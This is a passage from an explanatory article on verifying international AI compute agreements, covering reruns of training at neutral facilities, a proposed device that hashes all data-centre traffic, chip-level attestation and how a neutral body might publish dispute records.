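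Reviewers could repeat only a small part of a large run. A neutral facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation would need about nine days to repeat a thousandth of a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and about three months to repeat a hundredth. MIRI's draft lists such reruns as a possible verification method. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check confidential material without revealing it. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

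### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

An operator might declare one workload honestly and conceal another. To catch this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data line between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash everything passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data.

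The verifier could later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The operator would send the customer's question and the model's answer to a secure facility, which would run the model again and check whether the result produced the same hash. If enough samples matched, and the declared work accounted for the chips' time, the operator would have had little computing capacity for a secret workload.

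The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handled. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is under 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and they expect better data management to reduce the storage cost greatly.

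Two hostile governments would also have to trust the device, so the design splits the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes. The operator receives a copy of everything the verifier receives and can confirm that no secrets are leaving. Each side can watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. Very short pieces of text would still be a risk, because a verifier could hash all the likely phrases and look for a match. Hashing more text at a time solves this problem.

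So far this is a design, supported by calculations and a modest software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers and companies have built several of the parts at higher speeds, but nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues write that "Empirical validation of the setup is still required", and they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

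The design depends on three large assumptions. The monitored lines must be the only way for data to leave, so somebody has to guard the building against hidden cables and radio transmitters. The operator has to keep all its data for as long as the agreement requires. And the secure facility must be able to reproduce the original computations exactly or almost exactly.

Exact reproduction is the weakest point. Small differences in rounding can lead a model to choose a different word, so a verifier has to accept some answers that don't match perfectly. An operator could hide information in these word choices. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Newer software can make the computations exactly repeatable, which would solve most of this problem.

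Another limit is that the device monitors only what leaves the building. A state could train a forbidden model and use it on the same site, and might need to send out only a few short results. To catch this, inspectors would also have to monitor the cables between the chips or measure how hard the chips were working.

Chips could instead keep their own records. *Part III* of a series on such hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor beside each AI chip that could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done. Rivals would worry that the processor's designer had built in a backdoor. One remedy would be to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differed. Chips already in use lack this hardware, so traffic records could probably be introduced sooner.

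### When a state wants the quarrel

None of this can bind a government that wants a dispute. It can reject every answer, leak a private query, call an ordinary discrepancy an emergency or ignore the procedure altogether. Even a perfect record of a data centre's traffic would not dissuade a minister who had already chosen a target. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its own security.

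The procedure may still help other governments decide whether to join in sanctions or support an attack. If the accused state answered within five days, handed over records that matched its old hashes and admitted inspectors, those governments can see that the accuser had other ways to settle its doubts. If the accused state refused to do any of these, they have a better reason to take the charge seriously.

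They can know this only if somebody tells them, and most of the steps are confidential. Without revealing secrets, the neutral body could publish a few facts about each case that reached it: when the query arrived, when the answer came, whether inspectors got in and whether the discrepancy remained. It should publish them on a fixed schedule, whichever side they help, so that neither government can withhold the record when it becomes embarrassing.
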